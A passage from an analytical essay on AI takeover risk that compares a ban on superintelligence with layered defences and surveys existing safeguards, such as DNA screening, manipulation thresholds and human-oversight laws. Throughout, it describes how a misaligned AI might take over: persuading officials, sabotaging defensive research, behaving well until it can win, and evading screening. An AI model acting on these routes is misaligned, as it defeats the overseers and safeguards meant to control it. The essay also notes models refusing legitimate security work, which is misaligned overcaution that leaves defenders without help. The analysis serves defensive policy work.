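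MIRI thinks that most goals a superintelligence might have would be very bad for people and that many pathways lead to catastrophe, so its argument doesn't depend on any one weapon. If MIRI is right, blocking one pathway gains almost nothing. In *The Problem*, MIRI concedes that nobody can predict in detail what a superintelligence would do, but denies that this is a reason for hope, because someone who can't predict the winning lottery numbers still knows that a given ticket will probably lose. MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90% unless governments act aggressively and soon, and MIRI (2026) still calls catastrophe the most likely outcome if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods.

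They conclude that governments must stop anyone from building it. In the model, a ban targets the one step that every route shares, which is building the AI.

The argument is strong if the AI is far enough ahead, but it would count equally against every possible defence, so it doesn't establish how far ahead the AI must be. An AI slightly better than the best human scientists, in a world on guard against it, is a different opponent from one that can invent technology nobody has thought of.

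### Defenders with similar tools

Buterin's main complaint about *AI 2027* is that the leading AI gains enormous powers while everyone else's defences stay roughly where they are. Yet in the same story, medicine cures cancer and perhaps aging by 2029. He admits that people today couldn't quickly deploy many of the defences he describes. But he argues that if the strongest AI can cover prairies with factories by 2030, the second-strongest should be able to install air filters, germ-killing lamps, and sensors in people's buildings.

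His example for bodies is a set of measures against airborne disease. He guesses that cleaner air could cut transmission by a factor of four, immediate warnings to infected people by three, and a modest boost to the immune system by one and a half. Together they would cut it by a factor of 18 (4 × 3 × 1.5). Someone with measles infects about 12 to 18 others in a population without immunity, so the measures would bring that number down to one or less, and the outbreak would stop growing.

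The real effect would probably be smaller. The factors multiply fully only if each measure works as well alongside the others as it does alone, and somebody who is already isolating at home, for example, gains little from clean air at the office. A designer who knew about the measures could also make a disease that spreads better than measles, or one that spreads through food or water. But a disease that has to get past all the measures is harder to design, which helps the defenders even if the total factor is well below 18.

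Buterin expects defenders to have the long-run advantage in computer security, because a developer with a very good bug-finding AI can fix a program before releasing it. He knows this is more optimistic than the usual view among security experts. He thinks some bugs would remain because people want complicated things or don't care much about the quality of a minor app, but neither reason applies to software that keeps people alive. *AI 2027* imagines 100 million superintelligent copies, each thinking 2,400 times faster than a person. Buterin argues that if even they couldn't write secure code, superintelligence would be much weaker than the story assumes.

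That reply shows that such copies could write secure code, but in the story they work for the attacker, so it doesn't show that they would write it for people.

To defend against persuasion, Buterin proposes giving each person an AI that runs on their own device and is loyal to them. This extends Timothy Lee's chess argument about people advised by the second-best AI. The experiments on conspiracy theories give the proposal some support, since a second conversation with an AI undid the effect of false claims. Protecting everyone this way would take a long time, so Buterin suggests starting with the politicians, civil servants and programmers who make the most important decisions.

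These defences depend on one another. Buterin lists three conditions for the physical defences to work: local authorities must run them, so that the leading AI doesn't control them all; the AI must be unable to hack them all at once; and it must not control information so completely that nobody wants to defend themselves. If each condition had an independent 70% chance of holding (an invented figure), all three would hold about 34% of the time. So defenders can have shared steps too, and an attacker gains most by breaking one of them.

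### How far behind can the defenders be?

In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Kokotajlo (2025) agrees that a friendly AI and its company could prepare in time against any particular method of attack, such as a disease, but he doubts that a friendly AI would be close enough to the leading AI in capability. He thinks a six-month lead would probably be too large, because the stronger AI could find a method the defenders had missed or sabotage their preparations. He would feel better if several companies were within three months of one another, but he expects that making an AI trustworthy would delay a company by more than that.

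Tom Davidson, who co-wrote *The Industrial Explosion*, replies that an attacker who needs years to build factories and robots gives the defenders years as well, so a delay of six months seems fine. He is probably right if the engineering route requires a large industrial build-up, but if it requires only software or a small laboratory, six months could be enough to lose everything.

In an interview with 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice, Buterin explains that a small lead becomes a large one when progress speeds up. Suppose two developers' systems double in capability every six months, and one developer is six months behind. The leader's systems are then always twice as capable. If the doubling time shrinks to one month and the gap is still six months, the leader's systems are 2⁶ = 64 times as capable. Buterin's worst case is a sudden leap, such as the discovery of nanotechnology,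 that lets the leader find the remaining improvements before anyone else. The doubts about nanotechnology are therefore also reasons to think that defence is worth the effort.

Yudkowsky, in the same discussion, questions whether people would build defences in time even if they could. He asks why nobody built an AI in advance that could talk people out of delusions encouraged by other AIs, and where such an AI is now. He has a fair point that people are slow to prepare for harms they haven't yet seen. But the antivirus industry was useful even though it grew up after the first computer viruses, and a late defence can still help unless the first serious attack leaves no chance to respond.

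Owning a friendly AI may not be enough either. Steven Byrnes, who proposed the example of an AI with two robots and a solar panel, wrote a 2022 essay on what it would take to defend the world against hostile AI. He was pessimistic, partly because owners who obey the law and distrust drastic measures might not let a friendly AI do what the defence required.

People might bargain with an unfriendly AI. One reader of Kokotajlo's reply suggests that if several misaligned AIs were competing, one of them might side with humanity in return for, say, 80% of all future resources, which is more than it would get from a three-way split with its rivals. Another reader objects that people could not enforce the deal once the AI no longer needed them. That seems right for a self-sufficient AI, but during the start-up phase people can still withhold electricity and labour.

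### One gate or many?

Narayanan and Kapoor distrust any plan with a single point of failure. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute), they recommend resilience, which means acting before harm occurs so that society can limit the damage and recover. They place the main protection downstream of the AI model, where an attacker has to act in the world. For example, a model asked to write a persuasive email has no information about whether the email is for marketing or fraud, but an email filter, a browser and a trained employee can each stop the fraud.

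They consider catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative of the risks they discuss, but they think the same downstream defences would help against it. This fits the model, since human attackers and misaligned AIs share many steps. Anyone making a biological weapon needs materials, equipment and practical skill, whether an AI is advising them or has commissioned the work.

In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, from May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan compare defending institutions with restricting who may have powerful AI. They think the best models are at most a few months ahead of those that anyone can obtain, so restrictions can delay wider access by only that long. A breakthrough that made training cheap could then defeat the restrictions, and the damage would be worse if nobody had built other defenses.

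Restrictions can also take tools away from defenders. *AI as Normal Technology* warned that this would happen if developers trained models to refuse security work. Hugging Face ran into this problem in July 2026, when commercial models refused to analyse the attack on the company.

But Kapoor and Narayanan's own history of computer security includes a period when teenagers could take down major websites. They accept that the transition to AI won't be smooth by default, and that schools, hospitals and power grids will be at risk. Societies recovered from the early internet attacks because no attack gave the attacker lasting control. A successful AI takeover would remove the ability to recover, which is part of resilience.

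To see where they disagree with MIRI, suppose that a ban has a 70% chance of holding and that nobody builds the dangerous system if it holds.

| Protection | Calculation | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 | 60% |
| Defences for officials and helpers | 0.25 | 25% |
| Ban | 0.3 × 0.6 | 18% |
| Ban and defences | 0.3 × 0.25 | 7.5% |

On these figures, the ban reduces the risk more than the defences do, but adding the defences cuts the remaining risk by more than half. Kapoor and Narayanan would put the ban's figure much lower than 70%. MIRI would reject the 25% figure because it expects a superintelligence to get past both officials and helpers.

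The two strategies can also work against each other. Narayanan and Kapoor favour some measures that they admit might make a superintelligence harder to control, including open releases of AI models and wide access to AI for defence. Buterin also wants AI to be widely available, because he thinks defence becomes unrealistic when one actor gets far ahead. But he supports slowing down superintelligent AI, preferably through a treaty on the most advanced hardware. Better security, early warning and protection for whistleblowers are useful on all of these views, so a government can pursue them without knowing who is right.

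Governments tend to neglect resilience measures. Kapoor and Narayanan suggest this is because resilience needs laws, money and cooperation among many agencies, whereas a president can restrict AI companies with a single order. The need for such wide cooperation also weakens their proposal, because a defence that depends on hundreds of hospitals and local governments will be missing in many of them, and an AI that can switch will look for the ones without it.

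### Institutions as decision-makers

Companies and governments also decide whether anyone builds a dangerous system, how carefully developers test it and what it may control. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a company deploys a misaligned AI capable of takeover, and that a purely technical attack by such an AI succeeds half the time. The total risk of takeover is 25%. If better-informed boards and regulators cut the chance of deployment to 30%, the risk falls to 15%, even though a deployed AI's attack is still as likely to succeed.

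An AI with ordinary social skill could therefore still do most of its damage through people before any attack begins. In *AI 2027*, a committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4, which gives Agent-4's successor the time and access it needs for everything that follows. Protecting the judgement of the committee's ten members would have been a defence against the biological weapon at the end of the story.

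Kokotajlo and Davidson disagree about how well people could judge whether an AI was sabotaging defensive work. Davidson imagines a company that asks its AI for the 50 most promising defensive technologies and asks human experts for 50 of their own. If the experts come up with an excellent idea that the AI left out, that is some evidence of sabotage, and the company can train the AI not to do it again. Kokotajlo expects the AI to fund plenty of impressive projects and neglect only those that would stop it. He compares this with OpenAI today. Many people would like the company to limit its own power more strictly, but little happens because they can't agree on whether its failure to do so is sinister.

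Lukas Finnveden, another participant in the discussion, points out that the people who own an AI have far more power over it than a few charities have over OpenAI, so it should have a substantial effect if everyone at the company insisted on the defences. Kokotajlo grants this, but he was imagining leaders who trust their AI and a few junior employees who don't. In that case, the outcome depends on whether anyone listens to a worried employee, which has to do with how people run the institution and hardly at all with engineering.

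Speed makes good judgement harder. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes a scenario in which the past century's discoveries and events happen in ten years. The Cuban missile crisis, which lasted 13 days, would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer an ultimatum. His brother Robert later wrote that if they'd had to decide within a day, they would probably have taken a much riskier course.

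The paper recommends raising the chance that responsible and competent people hold the most powerful positions, and putting AI tools for collective decisions into use before the rush begins. It also points out that some preparations can't wait, because rivals may agree to share power while none of them knows who will win, but the winner has little reason to agree afterwards.

Better advice from AI would help decision-makers keep up, but it would also give a misaligned adviser more influence over them, so they would need a second opinion from an unrelated system.

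### Defences that work for a while

A defence can be useful even if it couldn't stop a superintelligence. *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* predicts that some misaligned systems would act early, while they were weaker than humanity or about equal to it, because they were overconfident, expected to be replaced or wanted something less than world domination. Ordinary security could defeat many of them.

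How much time we gain by defending institutions depends on how fast AI progresses. Suppose a defence holds until AI systems are four times as capable as they are now. It lasts two years if capability doubles every year, but only eight months if capability doubles every four months. Buterin thinks superintelligence would be less dangerous in ten years than in three, but only because he expects people to use the extra years to prepare.

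A failed attack would also give people badly needed evidence of the danger, since it is much easier to pass a law after a close call than after a warning from experts. But good defences can deter the attacks that would provide this evidence. An AI that expects to lose has a reason to behave well and wait, so a country with good defences might see no attacks for years, conclude that its systems are trustworthy and give them more to run. The absence of attacks would be evidence of trustworthiness only if inspectors had other ways to check what the systems were trying to do.

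## Which defences exist, and which routes do they cover?

Governments and companies designed most existing defences to stop human criminals, terrorists and propagandists, but many of these defences would also hinder a misaligned AI. By late 2026, defenders had done more to counter engineering routes to takeover than social ones, and had hardly begun to address the handover route.

### Company thresholds for manipulation

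Large AI developers publish safety frameworks, which list abilities that would make a model dangerous and describe how the company will respond. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) includes manipulation among these abilities. A model reaches the manipulation threshold if it can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, enough to make severe harm likely. The company calls this threshold exploratory because research on manipulation is at an early stage.

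If a model reaches the threshold, Google DeepMind will release it only after an internal review finds the remaining risk acceptable. The company recommends only moderate protection against theft of the model, arguing that manipulation does its damage fairly slowly and that society can defend itself against large-scale misuse. The second argument is more convincing for mass propaganda than for a private approach to one minister.

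The threshold also concerns people who misuse a model to manipulate others. A separate part of the framework covers models that might undermine their operators' control. Its warning signs are that a model understands its own situation and can get round basic oversight, and it has no threshold for persuasion. Frontier Risk's newsletter review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, adds that the company still relies on its own judgement, with little accountability to outsiders.

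OpenAI used to track persuasion as a risk but has stopped. Its first framework, from 2023, reserved the highest persuasion rating for a model that could get almost anyone to act against their own interests. OpenAI's revised *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks only biology and chemistry, hacking, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI now tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to undo, and it decided that persuasion didn't qualify. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says the company handles persuasion by other means, such as rules for how its models behave and investigations of misuse.

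The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected that persuasion was no longer even on OpenAI's list of subjects for further research. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe, quoted by Fortune (2025), suggested that OpenAI might now see persuasion as a matter for society and regulators. OpenAI's criteria make sense for election propaganda, which works slowly and whose effects voters can partly undo at the next election, but they suit a takeover badly. An AI that gained control of an army through persuasion could do irreversible harm even if each conversation looked harmless.

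OpenAI updated its rules for model behaviour in October 2026, with more emphasis on honesty and on helping users make their own decisions. But the company says its current models don't yet fully follow the new rules, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*.

There is some evidence on whether developers' safeguards work. In tests from August 2025, leading models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic nearly always agreed to argue for conspiracy theories and controversial opinions. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, from the research group FAR.AI, found that newer GPT and Claude models had improved while Gemini had got worse. Google DeepMind's framework includes a manipulation threshold, while OpenAI had dropped persuasion from its own, so the results suggest that outsiders can't learn much about a company's models from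 its written framework. They don't show that Google DeepMind's threshold failed, because the test measures whether a model will try to persuade and the threshold is about whether it succeeds.

Google DeepMind (2026) also tested whether chatbots succeed at manipulating people. It randomly assigned volunteers to a chatbot or to material without AI, explicitly instructed some of the chatbots to manipulate, and compared people's attitudes and actions afterwards. Such experiments can help show when a model has become dangerous, but they don't test any defence against it.

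### European rules and disclosure laws

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, requires developers of the most capable models to always assess the risks of weapons of mass destruction, hacking, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Harmful manipulation includes attempts to influence powerful decision-makers as well as large populations, so the code comes closer to describing a social takeover than either company's framework does. OpenAI signed the code, so it has agreed to assess manipulation even though its own framework no longer tracks it.

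Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused. But the EU's AI Act gives all developers of such models a general duty to assess and reduce serious risks, and the European Commission has had the power to fine them since August 2026. In 2025, the Commission's AI Office reported having more than 125 staff for all its work on AI. It's too early to know whether the code has made any model less manipulative.

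Other laws require AI systems to identify themselves. Since August 2026, the AI Act has required companies to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with a machine, unless this is obvious. In California, it has been illegal since 2019 to use a bot that hides what it is in order to sell something or influence a vote. US federal rules also forbid people to impersonate companies or government agencies.

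Regulators have punished at least one well-known impersonation. In January 2024, a political consultant sent New Hampshire voters automated calls that used an AI imitation of President Biden's voice to discourage them from voting in a primary. The Federal Communications Commission fined him $6 million, although a jury later acquitted him of criminal charges. Such a fine may deter other consultants, but not an escaped AI with no legal identity or known bank account.

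Disclosure may not weaken persuasion much even when everyone obeys the law. In a 2025 experiment, Isabel Gallegos and colleagues showed about 1,600 Americans policy arguments written by AI. Telling people that an AI had written the text made no clear difference to how much it changed their minds. Disclosure is more useful against impersonation. The Arup employee who sent $25 million to criminals probably would not have done so if his fake colleagues had been labelled as fakes. But criminals don't label their fakes, so companies also need a way to check who is calling.

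### Screening orders for DNA

People who want to build a virus from its genetic sequence, or test a newly designed protein, usually order DNA from a commercial supplier. Suppliers that screen their orders compare each sequence with known dangerous ones and check that the customer is legitimate. Screening is therefore a useful way to stop an AI that can design a weapon but can't make one.

The White House issued a policy on DNA screening on 5 November 2026. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that scientists who receive federal money for biology must buy DNA, and the machines that make it, from certified suppliers. The National Institute of Standards and Technology will test the screening software, and anyone who breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years. The policy doesn't take full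 effect until October 2027, and it doesn't apply to privately funded laboratories. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* cites an estimate that about a quarter of US research on human pathogens has no federal funding.

The rules elsewhere are weaker or unfinished. The table draws mainly on *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026).

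| Place | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|
| United States | Binding on federally funded buyers, in full from October 2027; bills in Congress would cover everyone |
| European Union | Proposed law with fines of up to 5% of global revenue; adoption expected in 2027 |
| United Kingdom | Voluntary guidance since 2024; ministers are considering a law |
| New Zealand | Bill stalled by a dispute over genetically modified organisms |
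| China | No national requirement; some large suppliers screen voluntarily |
| India | No national requirement |

The source for the British plans is The Straits Times' *Britain plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons*, which quotes unnamed officials. A wider law has unusually broad support in the United States. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) describes an open letter supporting such a law, signed by the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and leaders of American companies that make DNA, among others. Mehta and Hopkins think a law covering the whole US market could affect roughly half of the world's DNA orders, because foreign suppliers want American customers.

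*Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 69 of more than 700 known suppliers of synthetic nucleic acids worldwide, about 10%, have screening that outsiders can identify. Others may screen without announcing it, and the 69 probably fill far more than 10% of orders, since large companies are more likely to be among them. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* estimates that China has about 34% of the world's suppliers, so American and European laws alone would leave a large gap.

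An attacker needs only one careless supplier. The biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030 (Joshua, Janika and Tessa, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*). With 700 suppliers, that could still leave up to 140 that don't do both, so Sentinel Bio also wants to make those suppliers hard for an attacker to identify. Suppliers that do screen may not do it well. Zakaria and colleagues cite a test in which most suppliers, including members of the industry's screening consortium, filled worrying orders from a made-up customer.

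Around October 2023, Microsoft researchers found that freely available AI tools could redesign toxic proteins so that screening programs no longer recognised them. Microsoft Research says the main screening companies had a first fix within about two weeks. The team then tested the fix on variants of 72 proteins, told suppliers around July 2024, and published the work in October 2025. The updated programs caught many more of the variants that seemed most likely to work, though the researchers judged which would work by computer and didn't make the proteins.

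This was a quick and responsible repair, but the programs can still only detect proteins that somewhat resemble ones biologists already know. The machines in Yudkowsky's story probably wouldn't resemble anything on a list. A supplier might stop an order for them by asking who the customer was and what the protein was for, but an AI could prepare for those questions with a front company and a plausible research project.

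### Watching for disease and repairing software

If screening fails, disease surveillance can still give people time to respond. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention runs a programme that tests sewage for signs of infection at more than a thousand sites. It has cost about $125 million a year, and the Trump administration's budget proposal for 2026 would have cut that to about $25 million. Such programmes mostly look for viruses that officials have chosen in advance. Researchers are testing methods that read all the genetic material in a sample, which could reveal an unknown virus because its share of that material keeps growing. An early warning is useful only if people can act on it, for example with masks, clean air or a vaccine.

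Defenders of computer systems have more results to report. DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran a contest with $29.5 million in prizes for AI systems that find and repair software flaws without human help. The organisers planted 63 flaws for the final in August 2025, and the systems found 54 of them and repaired 43. The systems also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted.

Newer models work on a larger scale. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that OpenAI used a specialised model to find 81 unknown flaws in the Firefox browser that its developer, Mozilla, rated as serious. The model also helped write working attacks on 948 flaws, 588 of them previously unknown, in Linux, the operating system on most of the world's servers. OpenAI has reported 304 critical Linux flaws to Linux's maintainers, with proposed repairs, and Mozilla has begun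 to release its own fixes.

These are OpenAI's own figures, and they count flaws found rather than computers protected. Firefox updates itself on most people's machines, but Linux also runs on routers and factory equipment that owners may not update for years. A model that finds flaws for defenders can also find them for attackers, so OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber only to a small group of vetted customers. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, from September 2026, had already placed GPT-6 Astra at the highest hacking level in the company's framework, which requires stronger safeguards before release.

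### Keeping people in charge of decisions

Many laws already require a person to take part in important decisions, though few were written with AI takeover in mind. In the EU, people generally have a right not to face purely automated decisions that seriously affect them, such as refusal of a loan. In 2023, the EU's highest court ruled that a credit score can count as such a decision if the lender relies on it heavily, which makes it harder for companies to avoid the rule by having a person sign off as a formality. But the rule has wide exceptions, and the UK relaxed its version in 2025. The EU's AI Act will also require human oversight of AI systems in high-risk uses such as hiring and policing, but that duty was not yet in force in late 2026.

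A 2025 White House memorandum requires federal agencies to keep human oversight of AI that affects people's rights or safety. Financial rules usually require less. For example, EU firms that trade by algorithm must be able to cancel all their orders at once, but they can let computers choose the trades.

Military rules are also looser than people often assume. The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but doesn't require a person to approve each attack. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Their agreement isn't a treaty, and neither country can inspect the other's systems.

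A human decision-maker may not provide much protection. In 2022, the legal scholar Ben Green reviewed 41 policies that required people to oversee government algorithms, and concluded from research on such oversight that people mostly can't do what the policies expect. An official checking 400 AI recommendations in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each. These rules also protect only individual decisions, so officials could still sign every document while understanding less each year of what they sign.

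Limits on what AI can own are patchier. Idaho, North Dakota and Utah have passed laws against treating AI as a legal person. Delaware, where many large American companies register, requires a corporation's directors to be human. But the limited liability company that Lynn LoPucki describes doesn't need directors, so an AI might be able to run one through its founding agreement. An Ohio bill introduced in 2025 would close much of this gap by forbidding AI systems to own property or manage companies. Even under that law, an AI could pay a person to own things on its behalf.

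OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes a more direct limit. The company wants shared standards that restrict how intelligent AI may become relative to people, and suggests measuring this partly by how well a model predicts text. Such a limit could slow the handover, because people who could still follow the AI's reasoning would lose their part in decisions more slowly. But this is only a proposal, and a model within the limit could still be cheap enough to replace most office workers.

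### Control during the start-up phase

Developers try to keep their models on computers that people can switch off, and Google DeepMind says that protection against theft also helps with this. Developers also monitor what the models do. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI's new monitoring requires about 20% more computing power. That is a large burden for a company in a race, and a reason to worry about competitors that don't take it on. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, OpenAI also paused some training and research until it could meet a tougher security standard.

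Outsiders have begun to check this work. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that staff from four research groups, including METR, would work inside the company to examine its models, safeguards and monitoring. This could give the public a second opinion on whether a model is trustworthy, although OpenAI invited the assessors and could presumably end the arrangement.

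Fewer rules cover the machines an AI would need later. EU law requires emergency stop controls on most industrial machinery, including factory robots, but someone has to be there to use them.

A route is "covered" if a binding measure applies to most of the relevant activity and there is good evidence that the measure works. None of the measures in the table below meets that standard for any route.

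| Measure | Social route | Engineering route | Handover route | Start-up phase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company thresholds and the EU code | Partly covered: some developers test for manipulation, mainly with human misuse in mind. | Partly covered: developers restrict models that are very good at hacking or biology. | Uncovered: no threshold limits how much authority people give to AI. | Partly covered: some developers check whether a model could evade oversight. |
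| Disclosure and impersonation laws | Partly covered: they deter people and companies, but not an AI that ignores the law. | Uncovered: an AI can exploit a software flaw without talking to anyone. | Uncovered: people can hand authority to an AI they know is an AI. | Partly covered: workers who know that an AI has hired them can refuse or report it. |
| DNA screening | Uncovered: an AI needs no DNA to bribe or deceive people. | Partly covered: it can catch known threats, but many suppliers don't visibly take part. | Uncovered: firms can hand over authority without any laboratory work. | Partly covered: customer checks make it harder for an AI to get laboratory help. |
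| Disease surveillance | Uncovered: it gives no warning of bribery or deception. | Partly covered: it can reveal an outbreak early but can't prevent one. | Uncovered: a handover causes no outbreak to detect. | Uncovered: it can't show who is supplying an AI with chips or power. |
| AI that repairs software | Uncovered: an employee can still give away a password. | Partly covered: AI finds many flaws, but some owners install repairs late or never. | Uncovered: firms give AI systems access on purpose. | Partly covered: an escaped AI has more trouble stealing secure computers. |
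| Rules on human decisions and AI ownership | Partly covered: a second person may spot a deception before approving a decision. | Uncovered: an attacker doesn't ask for approval. | Partly covered: they protect some decisions but not people's overall share of power. | Partly covered: they make it harder for an AI to run a company in its own name. |
| Security and monitoring at AI companies | Partly covered: staff may catch a model deceiving them. | Partly covered: staff may catch a model preparing an attack. | Uncovered: a model that does its job well raises no alarm. | Partly covered: people can shut down a model they catch, but much of the checking is voluntary. |
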